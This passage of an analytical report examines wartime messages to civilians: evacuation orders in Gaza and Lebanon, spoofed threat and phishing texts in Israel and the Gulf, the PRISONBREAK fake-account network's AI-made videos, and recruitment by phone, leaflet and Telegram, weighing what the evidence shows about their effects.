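The number of adults in Gaza is the pre-war adult population minus those who died or left. Suppose 1,000,000 adults are in Gaza on some day and Facebook counts 200,000 users. Each user then represents five adults, so 60,000 users in Rafah would mean 300,000 adults there. The researchers recalculated this ratio every day, separately for men and women. A blackout that halves Facebook use everywhere doesn't change the estimate, but one that reduces use more in one district than in others will make it look, wrongly, as if people are leaving that district.

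The Facebook study measured displacement by adding up the increases in every district that had more people than before the war. This total peaked at 70% of the adult population, or about 750,000 people. The United Nations had put displacement at 85% of Gaza's population as early as December 2023. Both figures can be right, because the Facebook method misses people who moved within a district and movements between districts that cancel out.

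Darin and colleagues then compared departures with building damage detected in satellite radar images, violent incidents recorded in a conflict database, and evacuation orders listed in a register compiled for Forensic Architecture's *Humanitarian Violence in Gaza*. A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.

The pattern changed as the war went on. Until 1 December 2023, departures correlated most strongly with deadly incidents, at up to 0.48. From then until 22 January 2024, when the block map came into use, they correlated most strongly with the number of evacuation orders over the previous one or two weeks. The correlation peaked at 0.56 for orders issued three to four days before people left. After 22 January, departures correlated most strongly with recent ground operations, at 0.52. The correlation with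 orders was 0.38, and there was no longer a delay between orders and departures.

The best evidence that orders moved people seems to come from the middle period. Building damage in those weeks tended to rise a day or two after departures, which suggests that many residents left before the heaviest strikes. But Darin and colleagues warn that their correlations cannot establish causes. They also tested many variables, at eleven time lags, in only five districts, so a few strong correlations could have arisen by chance.

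People moved in response to news as well as orders. Residents began returning to northern Gaza three days before the truce of November 2023 took effect. Rafah's population peaked at 979,000 adults on 7 February 2024, three months before the Israeli military ordered people to leave, and then fell as Israeli officials talked publicly about invading.

### Separating the message from the bombing

People who leave after an evacuation order may be responding to the bombing that comes with it. To isolate the effect of the order, researchers would have to compare people who received it with people under the same bombardment who did not. No published study appears to have made this comparison in Gaza.

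Researchers can come closer to that comparison with hurricanes. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) tracked more than 2 million phone users around the time of Hurricane Irma. About 58% of people under a mandatory order left home, against 33% of people under no order. The 25-point gap probably overstates the orders' effect, since officials order people out of the most dangerous places, where more would have left anyway. But many people without an order lived through the same storm safely, so researchers have a comparison group.

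Gaza has no such group. CIR found that the orders issued from January to July 2025 covered 500 of the 623 blocks, 478 of them more than once. Yet 56% of the 215 violent incidents it verified happened outside the areas the military had told people to leave or avoid.

Some orders named a block in the text but left it unshaded on the map, which accidentally gave that block a weaker warning. Comparing departures from such a block with departures from a correctly shaded one next door might have shown how much the stronger warning mattered. But researchers would need location data for individual blocks, and the Facebook counts covered whole districts. Facebook also stopped supplying counts by current location in May 2024, so nobody can repeat even the Oxford analysis for Gaza City in 2025.

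Sleiman (2026) describes a case from Lebanon in which the Israeli military posted a map of part of Beirut's southern suburbs on the night of 3 October 2024. The marked buildings were empty by morning and the strike came two days later, so the strike itself did not empty them. But Israel was bombing the surrounding suburbs at the time, so the residents had good reason to believe the map.

Departures probably cannot be divided neatly into a share caused by the messages and a share caused by the bombing. A text from a military that had never bombed anyone would probably persuade few people to leave, while bombing alone would frighten people without telling them which streets were next. If The Jerusalem Post is right that Gazans came to obey general warnings faster after 2023, earlier attacks helped make later messages effective.

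### Protection or coercion

The military describes the orders as a precaution that temporarily directs people from areas of intense combat to less dangerous places where aid is available. It told the BBC that the orders had "saved countless civilian lives". Avihai Mandelblit, a former Israeli attorney general, conceded to NPR in December 2023 that conditions in the south were bad but argued that many more civilians would die if they stayed in Khan Younis during such heavy fighting. The military also says it cannot fight Hamas without endangering civilians because Hamas operates among them, including in humanitarian zones.

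This argument is hard to dismiss, because once an attack is certain, a person in its path is usually better off knowing about it. But it takes the attack as given and depends on people having somewhere safer to go.

Evidence about the areas where Israel told people to go weakens the military's case. *Are hospitals collateral damage?*, a study of the first six weeks of the war, found 38 craters from 2,000-pound bombs close enough to endanger hospitals in the area where Israel had sent people. CIR found that 27 of the 61 evacuation orders it studied in 2025 were followed within five days by at least one violent incident in the recommended area. These figures show that obeying an order did not guarantee safety, but they cannot show whether moving lowered a person's risk, because CIR counted only filmed incidents and crowded places have more people to film them.

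The area where Israel told people to go also shrank, from the southern 63% of Gaza in October 2023 to a humanitarian zone covering about 17% by May 2024. In July 2024 the military sent people to western Gaza City and ordered them out less than 24 hours later, as Human Rights Watch's *Screenshot of two evacuation orders shared on X/Twitter* shows. The next month the military removed a district from the humanitarian zone, citing "significant terrorist activity" there, according to DW's *Israel expands evacuation orders in Gaza's south* (2024). That may have been a real military reason, but it did not help people who had moved there on the military's advice.

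Critics conclude that the orders served to drive people out. In *The Israeli Regime's Evacuation Orders in Gaza and Lebanon* (2026), the Palestinian refugee rights group BADIL calls the orders a cover for forced displacement, which the law of war forbids. B'Tselem regards the displacement as part of a genocide. A displacement monitoring group quoted in The National's *The human toll of Israel's 'evacuation orders' in Gaza* argues more narrowly that people who must leave or face bombing have no real choice, whatever the army calls the order.

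Whether people can go home afterwards is better evidence of an evacuation order's purpose than its wording, since a precaution should end when the danger does. Israel let about half a million people return to the north during the ceasefire of early 2025, which counts against the view that it always meant the displacement to be permanent. Later events support the critics. At least 88% of the areas that Israel ordered people to leave between January and July 2025 later became part of a buffer zone closed to civilians, CIR found, and by late July that zone covered 76% of Gaza. In March 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said publicly that his government would carry out a plan for the "voluntary migration" of Gaza's people. His statement makes it harder to treat the lasting displacement as an unintended result of the fighting, although it is not evidence of why an officer issued a particular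 order.

The military used the same channels for propaganda. Its Arabic-language spokesman posted evacuation instructions alongside videos that blamed Hamas for Gazans' suffering. Palestinians reported leaflets that invited them to "join the winning family" and turn against Hamas, according to The Jerusalem Post. A resident who distrusted the propaganda still had to take the next evacuation warning seriously.

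The orders have continued since the October 2025 ceasefire. DeCamp's *Israel Ramps Up Forced Evacuation Orders, Strikes on Buildings Across Gaza* (2026) describes a case from September 2026 in the Bureij refugee camp. A neighbour told Abdallah Abu Gharqoud that a caller had said their whole block was about to be bombed. The call probably saved his family's lives, because they had barely reached the street with the children and some belongings when the strike destroyed the entire block.

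## Threats, false alerts and calls to revolt in the wars with Iran

Many of the messages that civilians in Israel, Iran and the Gulf states received during the wars of 2025 and 2026, and in the months between them, came from senders who hid or faked their identity. These civilians had less information for judging a message than people in Gaza, where the evacuation orders came openly from the Israeli military and recipients could see and hear what it was doing nearby.

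### Threats and offers to Israelis

During the fighting in early 2026, Israeli phones received a Hebrew text that made no demands but threatened the recipients: "You and your family are a target for us. Wait for death." According to Salem, it blamed them for the deaths of thousands of Palestinian children and was signed in the name of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

Other texts with the same signature told people to leave the country. IBTimes UK's *'Your Leaders Are Lying to You'* (2026) describes one from the second week of the war, which claimed that Iran had destroyed the last American radar in the region and that no shelter was safe. Another, on 19 March, began "Netanyahu is dead", according to ynet's *'Netanyahu is dead' and ‘shelter app’*. The prime minister was alive, and people could easily check this, so the false claim probably made the rest of the message less believable.

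The signature is weak evidence of who sent these texts. ynet looked into the March messages with the National Cyber Directorate, Israel's cyber defence agency, and found that the attackers had used a familiar method, which is to break into an account that a company uses to text its customers, change the sender name and text everyone on the company's list. Anyone able to do that could sign as the Guards. The radar text matched a claim on the Guards' website, but a forger could have read the website too. Iran is still the most likely source, because it had a motive and hackers linked to it were active throughout the war. It is less clear whether the Guards sent the texts themselves, since the UAE's head of cybersecurity said Iranian proxies kept attacking from outside Iran after its internet went down.

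Israelis were already receiving invitations to spy for Iran before that war. In September 2025, three months after the first war ended, they received phone calls with a recorded message in broken Hebrew that offered agents a "competitive salary, full security". Thousands received a similar offer by text that December, according to i24NEWS's *Thousands of Israelis receive suspicious SMS inviting them to work for Iran*.

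Overnight on 11–12 May 2026, about five weeks into a ceasefire, thousands of Israelis received a batch of Hebrew texts, some from a sender called "IntelOp", that mixed threats with offers. Israel Hayom's *Threatening messages from Iran sent to thousands of Israelis* reproduces several. One invited recipients to contact an Iranian embassy or a "cyber operative" online, and another offered to buy videos of the war. A third warned, "Soon you will see the sun in the night sky". A fourth complained that Israelis had to sacrifice themselves for a prime minister who would never face justice, which was close to what some Israelis were saying themselves. Recipients could mark sensitive sites on an online map, according to QOSHE's *Iran sends mass text message to Israelis, inviting them to share intelligence* (2026), a Times of Israel report.

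Israel's police and its cyber directorate both blamed Iran but disagreed about the purpose. The Jerusalem Post reported that the police called the texts an attempt by Iranian intelligence to recruit Israelis at home and abroad. The directorate thought the aim was to "create panic". It told ynet that the operation's only objective was to undermine Israelis' peace of mind and make them feel digitally persecuted (*Iranian message attack raises concern among thousands of Israelis*). Israel Hayom reported that the directorate also suspected that the senders were trying to trick people into sending personal information.

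Both bodies may be right, because bulk texts cost so little that a sender can frighten thousands of people while looking for one recruit. But the two aims conflict. One man told ynet he had received six texts from different numbers within an hour, and someone who gets a job offer and a threat in the same hour has good reason to suspect a trap. Israel has no Iranian embassy, so a recipient there who wanted to accept would have had to do so online, probably on Telegram, where Iranian recruiters already worked. Israel has arrested and indicted people whom Iran recruited online, but the reports do not connect any of them with these texts. The only recorded response is alarm, with many recipients contacting ynet during the night. The directorate told people to delete the messages, not to forward them and to call its hotline.

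Later that year, on 9 November, residents of northern Tel Aviv found leaflets in their letterboxes with QR codes that led to a website threatening Israel, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Жители Тель-Авива обнаружили в своих почтовых ящиках угрозы иранских хакеров* (2026), whose headline blames Iranian hackers. Phone companies can't filter paper leaflets, but someone has to deliver them, so the hackers, if they were responsible, had help in the city.

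Iranians received death threats too, although the best-documented ones went to members of the Basij, a militia that suppresses protests in Iran. Bar (2026), in *Death threats sent to thousands of Basij members*, reported in early March that an unknown sender had texted thousands of them, telling them to surrender or defect. They all received the same message, but the sender had evidently obtained a list of members' numbers, whereas the senders of the Hebrew threats seem to have used whatever customer lists they could steal.

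### False alerts

A threat can frighten people who know exactly who sent it. A false alert works only if people think it is genuine.

During the June 2025 war, thousands of Israeli phones received Hebrew alerts telling people to avoid bomb shelters because militants planned to get inside and attack them. Researchers and officials attributed the alerts to Iran, according to the New York Times article *Israel and Iran Usher in New Era of Psychological Warfare*, by Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon. An official at Iran's United Nations delegation declined to answer the newspaper's questions about psychological operations. Anyone who obeyed the alerts would have faced Iranian missiles without shelter, so they could have killed people even if only a few believed them. No one has published a count of people who stayed out of shelters because of the alerts.

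In 2026 the false alerts carried malicious links. On 1 March, the second day of the war, the cyber directorate warned of texts telling Israelis to update the app of the Home Front Command, the military's civil defence body. On 19 March it warned of texts in the Command's name that offered an app for people in shelters, according to QOSHE's *Authorities warn Israelis of phishing attempt in fake Home Front Command messages* (2026), another Times of Israel report. Phones group texts by sender name, so some of the fakes appeared directly below genuine messages.

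Klepper (2026), in *‘There are a lot more attacks happening that aren’t being reported’*, describes a text, probably part of the same campaign, that some Android users received as they fled an Iranian missile strike. It offered real-time information about shelters, but its link installed spyware that gave hackers access to the phone's camera, location and data. Gil Messing of the cybersecurity firm Check Point said the text arrived in the same minute as the attack, which he called a first.

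If the sender timed the text to the strike, that would be strong evidence that Iran sent it, since few others know when Iran is about to fire. But sirens were sending millions of Israelis to shelters several times a day that month, so a bulk text sent at a random moment could easily have reached some of them on their way there. Ruling out coincidence would require the times of several texts and several strikes.

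Israelis could easily recognize a fake Home Front Command text if it linked to an app, because the Command never texts such links. People in Gaza and Lebanon had no comparable test, because real warnings also came from numbers they did not know.

In the United Arab Emirates, the text from "MOI" read, "You must report immediately in case of any security incident". The real Ministry of Interior warned people not to act on it. Salem treats the text as part of Iran's psychological campaign but gives no evidence of who sent it. Its purpose is unclear, but if it included a number or link for reports, the sender could have learned where missiles had landed. Iranian hackers were trying to learn this from security cameras.

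Other messages in the Gulf states imitated Israel's evacuation orders in Gaza and Lebanon, urging people to leave residential districts and areas near critical infrastructure. Some may have been real warnings, because Iran hit hotels in Dubai, residential towers in Bahrain, gas facilities in Qatar and airports in Kuwait. Salem does not match the messages with later strikes or report how many people left.

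Gulf governments tried to control what people shared about the attacks. The UAE arrested dozens of people, some for filming missile interceptions, and Qatar arrested more than 300 for filming or spreading what it called misleading information. Residents began to censor themselves even in private chats. This may have slowed the spread of false alerts, but it also made them harder to check, because neighbours were less likely to share videos showing that nothing had happened.

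### The texts of 23 February 2026

Five days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, thousands of Iranians received an anonymous text in Persian. It was addressed to "the oppressed people of Iran" and, according to Iranian state media, read "The US president is a man of action. Wait and see." The country was tense. Students had protested at five universities in Tehran that weekend, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Geneva that Thursday, according to SOFX's *Mass SMS Campaign Tells Iranians to ‘Wait’ as Trump Weighs Military Options* (2026).

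The text flattered Trump and expressed pity for Iranians, but it did not ask them to revolt. A sender who knew that bombing was coming might well have wanted people to stay at home until it started. On 28 February, the hacked prayer app announced that help had arrived. This alert seemed to follow on from the earlier text, but no evidence connects the two senders.

No one claimed responsibility. The best clue to the sender is the wording, which resembles a January post by the US State Department's Persian-language account that said "President Trump is a man of action". An American agency might have reused the slogan, but so might Israel, an exile group or anyone else who followed the account. Reports do not describe any response from recipients.

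### PRISONBREAK and the Evin strike

The most thoroughly documented attempt to start a revolt in Iran used a network of fake accounts on X, which *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) calls PRISONBREAK. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found the first 37 accounts, and he and researchers at Citizen Lab then raised the total to 53. The accounts posed as ordinary Iranians, and many used stock photos or pictures that hid the face. Nearly all were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after the start of 2025.

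When Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the accounts posted images and videos of supposed unrest. Two days later they urged Iranians to withdraw their savings and posted apparently AI-made video of crowds at cash machines. On 16 June one account posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC Persian article about officials fleeing the country, but the BBC confirmed it had never published the article. From 20 June the network told people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at 8 p.m. Iranians already protested this way, and some of the network's videos were other people's recordings, cropped and passed off as coming from the poster's own neighbourhood.

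On 23 June Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Fittarelli and colleagues used the posts' timestamps and Human Rights Watch's timing of the strikes to reconstruct what happened next.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account mentions an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another account, @KarNiloufar, posts a video of a blast at the prison gate |
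| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath appears on X |
| 12:09 | An account outside the network, @TelAviv_Tehran, posts an AI-made video of the prison on fire |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

The strike was real, but the 12:05 video was almost certainly fake. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared the six-second clip with a photograph of the gate that had been online since 2023. In both, the same tiles were missing from the wall and the same shrubs were bare, although photographs taken after the attack show leaves on the trees and shrubs. Someone had probably fed the old photograph to an AI video generator. The clip was grainy and black-and-white, like security camera footage, which helped hide its flaws. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared it, and The New York Times, the BBC and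 the German broadcaster ARD used it before withdrawing it.

The accounts told people that the attack was ending and the area was safe. Anyone who acted on this advice would have walked towards a site that Israel had bombed minutes earlier. Iranian authorities said the strikes killed 80 people, and security forces took control of the prison that afternoon.

Very few people saw most of these posts. The exception was a second, professionally edited video from @KarNiloufar, which combined AI-made images with apparently real footage of officials abusing detainees. It drew 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but no crowd came to free the prisoners.

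The network stayed active after the ceasefire on 24 June. Its accounts pretended to be Iranians whose salaries had not arrived, then posted about the country's water shortage. In August they promoted a song that used AI likenesses of three Iranian singers and had new lyrics calling for revolution. All three singers lived in Iran and had been imprisoned for supporting the protests of 2022–23, so the fake put them at risk of punishment for lyrics they had never sung. The song had 466 views on YouTube by the time the researchers published their findings.

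The recycled balcony videos were more typical of that war than the AI clips. *When Perception Becomes the Battlefield* (Ginsberg, 2026) cites an Israeli Internet Association study of 592 fact-checks from the twelve days of fighting. About a fifth of the false content was AI-made, while 70% was genuine footage with a misleading time, place or context. The study also found that 72% of the false content served Iranian interests, so PRISONBREAK, which worked against them, was a small part of the total. These percentages cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine and may be different for all posts.

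### Who was behind the network

Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that an Israeli agency, or a contractor working under its close supervision, most likely ran PRISONBREAK. They thought it less likely that the United States was responsible, and unlikely that any other government was.

Some of their evidence shows only that professionals ran the accounts. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain. At least 75% of the posts came through X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone. Posting increased at around 9:30 a.m. Tehran time and declined after 6:30 p.m., which fits an office day in Israel but also in much of the Middle East and eastern Europe. People at desks seem to have done the posting, although many of the pictures were made with AI.

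The researchers rely more on timing, arguing that nobody could easily have prepared the gate video and the longer edited one so quickly without knowing about the strike in advance. This argument is persuasive for the edited video, which appeared within an hour of the last bomb. It is less so for the gate video, which came 48 minutes after the first strike, because an AI tool can animate an old photograph in a few minutes. The researchers also concede that a professional group could conceivably have done the work without advance notice. Myers and colleagues reported that posts foreshadowing the attack had appeared in the hours before it, which would be much stronger evidence of inside knowledge. But the earliest PRISONBREAK post about the explosions that Fittarelli and colleagues identified came 35 minutes after the strikes began.

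The network's links to @TelAviv_Tehran also point towards Israel. That account uses an AI-made presenter to promote friendship between Israelis and Iranians, and it shared several of the network's videos. The researchers examined 83 accounts that had reposted one of its messages and found that 70 appeared to sell engagement. All 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. Saar's sharing of the gate video, which the researchers also cite, is weak evidence because the video also fooled newsrooms with no connection to the network.

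An Israeli official has denied that Israel spread the Evin images. The Israeli military declined to answer The New York Times' questions about psychological operations, and the Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*.

Later disclosures make the denial less credible but don't disprove it. In *Secret Mossad branch revealed*, Ilnai (2026) interviewed "O.", who founded the influence branch of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and headed it until early 2026. Ilnai describes a "poison machine" of fictitious accounts that Mossad runs to destabilize Iran's government, and online influencers that it created with AI. Ilnai does not mention PRISONBREAK, and writes that regime change was not a Mossad objective in June 2025, when PRISONBREAK was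 already calling for it. Israel was probably behind the network, but an agency other than Mossad or a contractor may have run it.

PRISONBREAK was one of at least two such campaigns. The Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker found that a private body with Israeli government support had funded fake accounts promoting Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Native Persian speakers ran the accounts and used AI tools to create the messages. This comes close to level three of automation, except that the accounts addressed the general public. Some PRISONBREAK accounts also shared Pahlavi's speeches.

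### What the numbers can show about effect

For most of these messages, the only public measures of effect are views and press coverage, and both are poor ones.

The Evin video's 46,000 views are not a useful estimate of how many Iranians watched it. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen anywhere in the world, and Iran blocks X. PRISONBREAK also inflated its figures by having its accounts reshare one another's posts and place them in discussion groups, including one with 17,600 members who joined to collect followers. Its balcony videos had 20,000 to 60,000 views each, but at least one with more than 25,000 drew few likes or replies.

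The empty street outside the prison is better evidence. It rules out a large effect, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. For example, if the 46,000 views came from 20,000 people, 2,000 of them in Tehran, and the post persuaded 1% of those 2,000 to go, then 20 people would have set out in a city of about 10 million.

Press coverage of a message shows that it reached journalists, who may then spread it further. Most people who saw the gate video probably saw it through news outlets. The Hebrew threats went to thousands of phones, and newspapers then printed screenshots of them for the whole country while the cyber directorate was asking people not to forward them. Paolo Napolitano, a risk analyst whom Salem quotes, said that the effect of Iran's campaigns was hard to determine but that they had "definitely" achieved a key objective. He said their main aim was to spread fear and uncertainty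 in the Gulf. But Iran was also firing hundreds of missiles and drones at Gulf cities, which would have frightened people even without the texts.

The fake accounts may even have helped the Iranian government. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* argues that the accounts, by imitating real protesters, reinforced the government's claim that foreigners manipulate protest in Iran. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at an Israeli research institute, made a similar criticism of the Pahlavi campaign. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the broken gates of Evin as a symbol of hope for many Iranians, while the Nobel laureate Narges Mohammadi and other prominent activists condemned the strike.

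The 2026 war was a larger test. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli plan to trigger Iranian uprising has failed to materialize* (2026) reported that Mossad's director, David Barnea, had told Netanyahu the agency could set off a revolt within days of the first strikes. Three weeks into the war, no revolt had begun. ynet's *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short* reported that intelligence officials blamed fear of the security forces. If they were right, more persuasive messages might have changed little, because many Iranians already disliked their government and stayed home for their own safety.

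O. told Ilnai that he had "no doubt" the government would fall much sooner because of the branch's work. No one can check this, because no one can observe what would have happened without that work. Mossad had been trying to influence young people and Pahlavi's supporters, but the protests of December 2025 began among the merchants of Tehran's bazaar, part of the government's traditional base. "We had no connection to it," another of Ilnai's sources said.

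The clearest success that Ilnai credits to the branch was much narrower, since it required ending only one man's career. In November 2022, during mass protests over the hijab law, the branch leaked a real photograph of an Iranian minister, Rostam Ghasemi, embracing a woman who was not his wife and wore no hijab. He resigned within days, officially because of ill health.

The senders sometimes know more about their results than the public does. Whoever texted the spyware link wanted people to install the spyware, and could measure success by counting the infected phones.

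Outsiders could still have studied the effects of the threats. If the senders used stolen customer lists, many Israelis received the texts while similar neighbors did not. A pollster could have asked both groups how safe they felt and whether they were thinking of leaving the country, ideally on the first morning, before newspapers showed the messages to people who had not received them. No such survey appears to exist.

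## Hotlines, live callers and chatbots

Most of the threats and fake posts in the wars with Iran were one-way communication, so the senders could only guess how people reacted. When recipients can answer, a sender can respond to their objections, find out who they are and ask for a small favour before a large one. Recipients can also ask questions and test whether the sender is genuine.

### Two calls to a dentist

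Mahmoud Shaheen, a dentist, gave the BBC an unusually detailed account of such a conversation, reported in *I’m calling from Israeli intelligence. We have the order to bomb*. His phone rang at about 6:30 a.m. on 19 October 2023 in al-Zahra, a part of Gaza that air strikes had barely touched. The caller spoke flawless Arabic, used Shaheen's full name and introduced himself as Abu Khaled of Israeli intelligence. He said he wanted to bomb three towers and told Shaheen to clear the area.

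Neighbours warned Shaheen that the call might be a hoax, so he asked the caller to fire a warning shot. A shot hit a tower, and another followed when he asked again. Shaheen kept the caller on the line for more than an hour and pleaded with him to wait while people got out. The families who fled false alarms in Lebanon a year later could not ask for a warning shot as proof, because they were listening to recordings.

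That evening a second man, who called himself Daoud, rang and said the morning's events had shown that Shaheen was a "wise man". He knew the name of Shaheen's son. He talked about Hamas killing children, then told Shaheen to evacuate more buildings. Later the orders changed, and Daoud said Israel would bomb more than 20 towers within two hours. Shaheen asked him to wait until morning, but Daoud refused. Shaheen objected that the area to the east was unsafe, so they agreed to send people to a university to the west.

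Shaheen's questions got him proof, some extra time and a different route, but Israel still destroyed at least 25 blocks of flats. At one point Daoud said he would not bomb without Shaheen's permission. Shaheen rejected that role, saying, "It's not Mahmoud Shaheen who will bomb al-Zahra." Daoud may have meant to reassure him, but giving permission might well have made him feel partly responsible for destroying his own neighbourhood.

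Apparently none of the neighbours died that day. The BBC could not verify what the callers said, but Shaheen's account fits satellite images and posts in a local Facebook group. The calls probably saved lives, although someone in the street was shouting about the towers before Shaheen's phone rang.

### What the caller learns

Israel's Channel 12 broadcast several phone conversations between Gazans and Unit 504, the intelligence unit behind the evacuation calls. In one, a man said he wanted to go south but that Hamas gunmen were blocking the road and firing at people's feet. He told the officer exactly where they were, and the military bombed them, according to The Jewish Link. In another, an officer told a man to leave at once because a strike was coming, then asked whether he had seen any gunmen, a question that is hard to refuse when the caller seems to know when strikes will happen.

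Some informants in Gaza did much more than answer questions: they agreed to film important roads with 360-degree cameras, and Israeli troops trained on the footage using virtual reality headsets. It is unclear whether any of them started by answering an evacuation call.

The figures on results come from the military. Early in the war, a senior officer in the unit said it had received "thousands of phone calls from collaborators", according to The Algemeiner's *IDF Provides Sneak Peek Into Operational Activity of Specialized Intelligence Unit*. The military credited the unit's efforts, which included interrogating 300 prisoners, with more than 300 new "terrorist incriminations". That figure does not show what the phone calls contributed. Officers conceded to Channel 12 that the callers who criticized Hamas might be outliers.

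### QR codes over Beirut

On 13 March 2026 an Israeli aircraft dropped thousands of leaflets over Beirut calling for Hezbollah's disarmament. One leaflet, quoted in L'Orient Today's *Israeli air force drops leaflets with QR code over Beirut* (2026), told readers who wanted "real change" that Unit 504 was "here to listen to you". According to the Lebanese Army's *Warning Against Scanning QR Codes and Accessing Links on Leaflets* (2026), the leaflet's two QR codes led to WhatsApp and Facebook accounts for contacting the unit, which recruits agents.

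Israel had already tried to recruit by leaflet in Lebanon in July 2006, when it offered "attractive financial compensation" for information, according to The Public Source's *Dispatches from the Lebanese Stronghold*. In the 2026 leaflet, it only invited people to get in touch and mentioned neither money nor secrets. This was a much smaller request, and an officer could decide what else to ask for after learning who had written.

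Unlike reading a paper leaflet, using its QR code can reveal information about the reader to the sender. SMEX warned that people who interacted with the codes could expose their phone number and Facebook account, and that a web page could record their type of phone, browser and network. Majd Dhaini, a cybersecurity expert, told L'Orient Today that a QR code "is not malware by itself", but that scanning one can lead to a phishing page or, in documented cases, exploit a flaw in the scanning software. Neither warning included evidence that these codes had infected a phone.

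The UN refugee agency passed on the Lebanese army's warning through its own WhatsApp channel (UNHCR, *Message from Lebanese Army on Dropped Flyers*). The public reports give no count of people who scanned the codes or wrote to the unit.

### The "Peace Talks" texts

On the evening of 7 July 2026, Lebanese phones received texts from a sender called "Peace Talks". L'Orient Today's *Negotiations* (2026) reported that one invited people to an 8:30 p.m. Zoom meeting for a "historic conversation between Lebanese and Israeli citizens". Another urged them to "break the taboo", and a link led to a Google Form for questions, according to The New Arab's *The mystery SMS campaign asking Lebanese to talk to Israelis* (2026).

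Israel was negotiating directly with Lebanon at the time, while still bombing it. The sender could have been a peace group, a government or anyone else able to pay for bulk texts. Mohamad Najem, SMEX's executive director, found no hacking attempt in the links. He guessed that someone was paying to promote normal relations with Israel and to collect data on people who were interested. He said the mobile operator should know who had bought the campaign, but a source at the telecommunications ministry said the ministry had been unaware of the texts and was looking into them.

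Whatever the sender wanted, the form could have produced a list of Lebanese people willing to talk to Israelis, with their email addresses and some of their political views. Such a list would be useful to a peace activist, Unit 504 or Hezbollah.

### Paid tasks on Telegram

IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* describes how Israeli prosecutors and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, believe Iranian recruiters approach Israelis. The recruiters send thousands of Telegram messages offering money for what look like routine jobs. The first may be to photograph a product in a supermarket, film a street corner or spray graffiti, and later tasks are more serious.

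Each completed task shows the recruiter that the recruit follows instructions, and it gives the recruit some money and something to hide. A recruit may be in trouble before he understands who is paying him. A Rishon LeZion man charged with photographing the home of former prime minister Naftali Bennett told investigators he had first thought he was working for criminals. He said he realized what he was involved in when he noticed security personnel there, according to Hidabroot, an Israeli religious website.

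Some recruits went as far as arson. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) describes an indictment that accuses Vladislav Victorsson, a 30-year-old from Ramat Gan, of hiding money and burning vehicles for an Iranian operative, and of agreeing to consider an assassination. Handlers can change their request when a recruit objects. According to the indictment described in Ynet's *Spies among us*, Mordechai Maman, a 72-year-old who met his handlers in Iran, told them that tight security made killing Israel's leaders impractical. They then discussed other attacks, possibly on Bennett or on mayors.

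The Shin Bet said that in 2025 it thwarted 120 incidents and 25 people were indicted for spying for Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) reported that *Haaretz* had counted at least 70 arrests by June 2026. Iranian agents had recruited nearly all of the suspects through social media. Most were young, and nearly all were poor or marginalized. None had access to classified information, and none seemed motivated by ideology. But these are only the people Israel caught, and a careful agent with a security clearance would be harder to catch. The success rate is also unknown, because nobody has published the number of people who ignored the offers.

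In December 2026 the authorities announced that they had arrested six more Israelis, including a soldier, according to Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026). The authorities suspect five of them of photographing places in Eilat, Ashdod and Netanya that autumn for cryptocurrency. Some of the suspects used a Telegram group called "The Agents", so they are very unlikely to have thought the work was innocent.

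### A surrender line for soldiers

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project has published more about its results, but it is aimed at soldiers rather than civilians. Russian soldiers who want to surrender can arrange it through a Telegram chatbot, according to I Want to Live's *About the project*.

In its first six months, the project counted more than 14 million visitors to its website and 9,836 applications, or about one application for every 1,400 visitors, according to Ukrinform's *I Want to Live project for Russians ready to surrender*. The Kyiv Independent corrected a report that treated the applications as surrenders. The applications were contacts, some from soldiers' relatives, and the number of surrenders was unknown.

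In January 2024, the *Financial Times* reported more than 26,000 contacts by phone and chatbot and just over 220 surrenders, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *More than 220 Russians surrendered via I Want to Live hotline* (2024). That is about one surrender for every 120 contacts. The rate among soldiers who seriously considered surrendering was probably higher, since the contacts include relatives and repeat callers. But some of those who surrendered might have done so without the hotline.

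The project now says on its website that "several thousand" soldiers have saved their lives by surrendering voluntarily, but it does not say how many of them contacted the project first.

### Automated conversation

Officers made the live calls to Gaza, and Israeli authorities describe the Telegram recruiters as Iranian operatives. Public accounts of the Beirut leaflets do not identify who or what answered the WhatsApp messages.

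The Ukrainian surrender line uses a chatbot, but it may not use a language model. Many Telegram bots offer a fixed menu and pass the answers to a person, and the project does not explain how its bot works. Even if a language model wrote the replies, they would go mainly to soldiers rather than civilians.

During the June 2025 war, nine Iranians living abroad told the Associated Press that robotic voices had answered when they phoned relatives in Iran, according to Arab News' *A woman tried to call her mom in Iran* (2025). One voice asked in broken English who was calling and introduced itself as "Alyssia". Another told the caller to imagine a walk through a peaceful forest. Five experts who heard recordings said the voices could be simple AI, a chatbot or a prerecorded message. A prerecorded message seems most likely, because the voices kept talking when callers spoke, and women in Britain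 and New York heard the same words.

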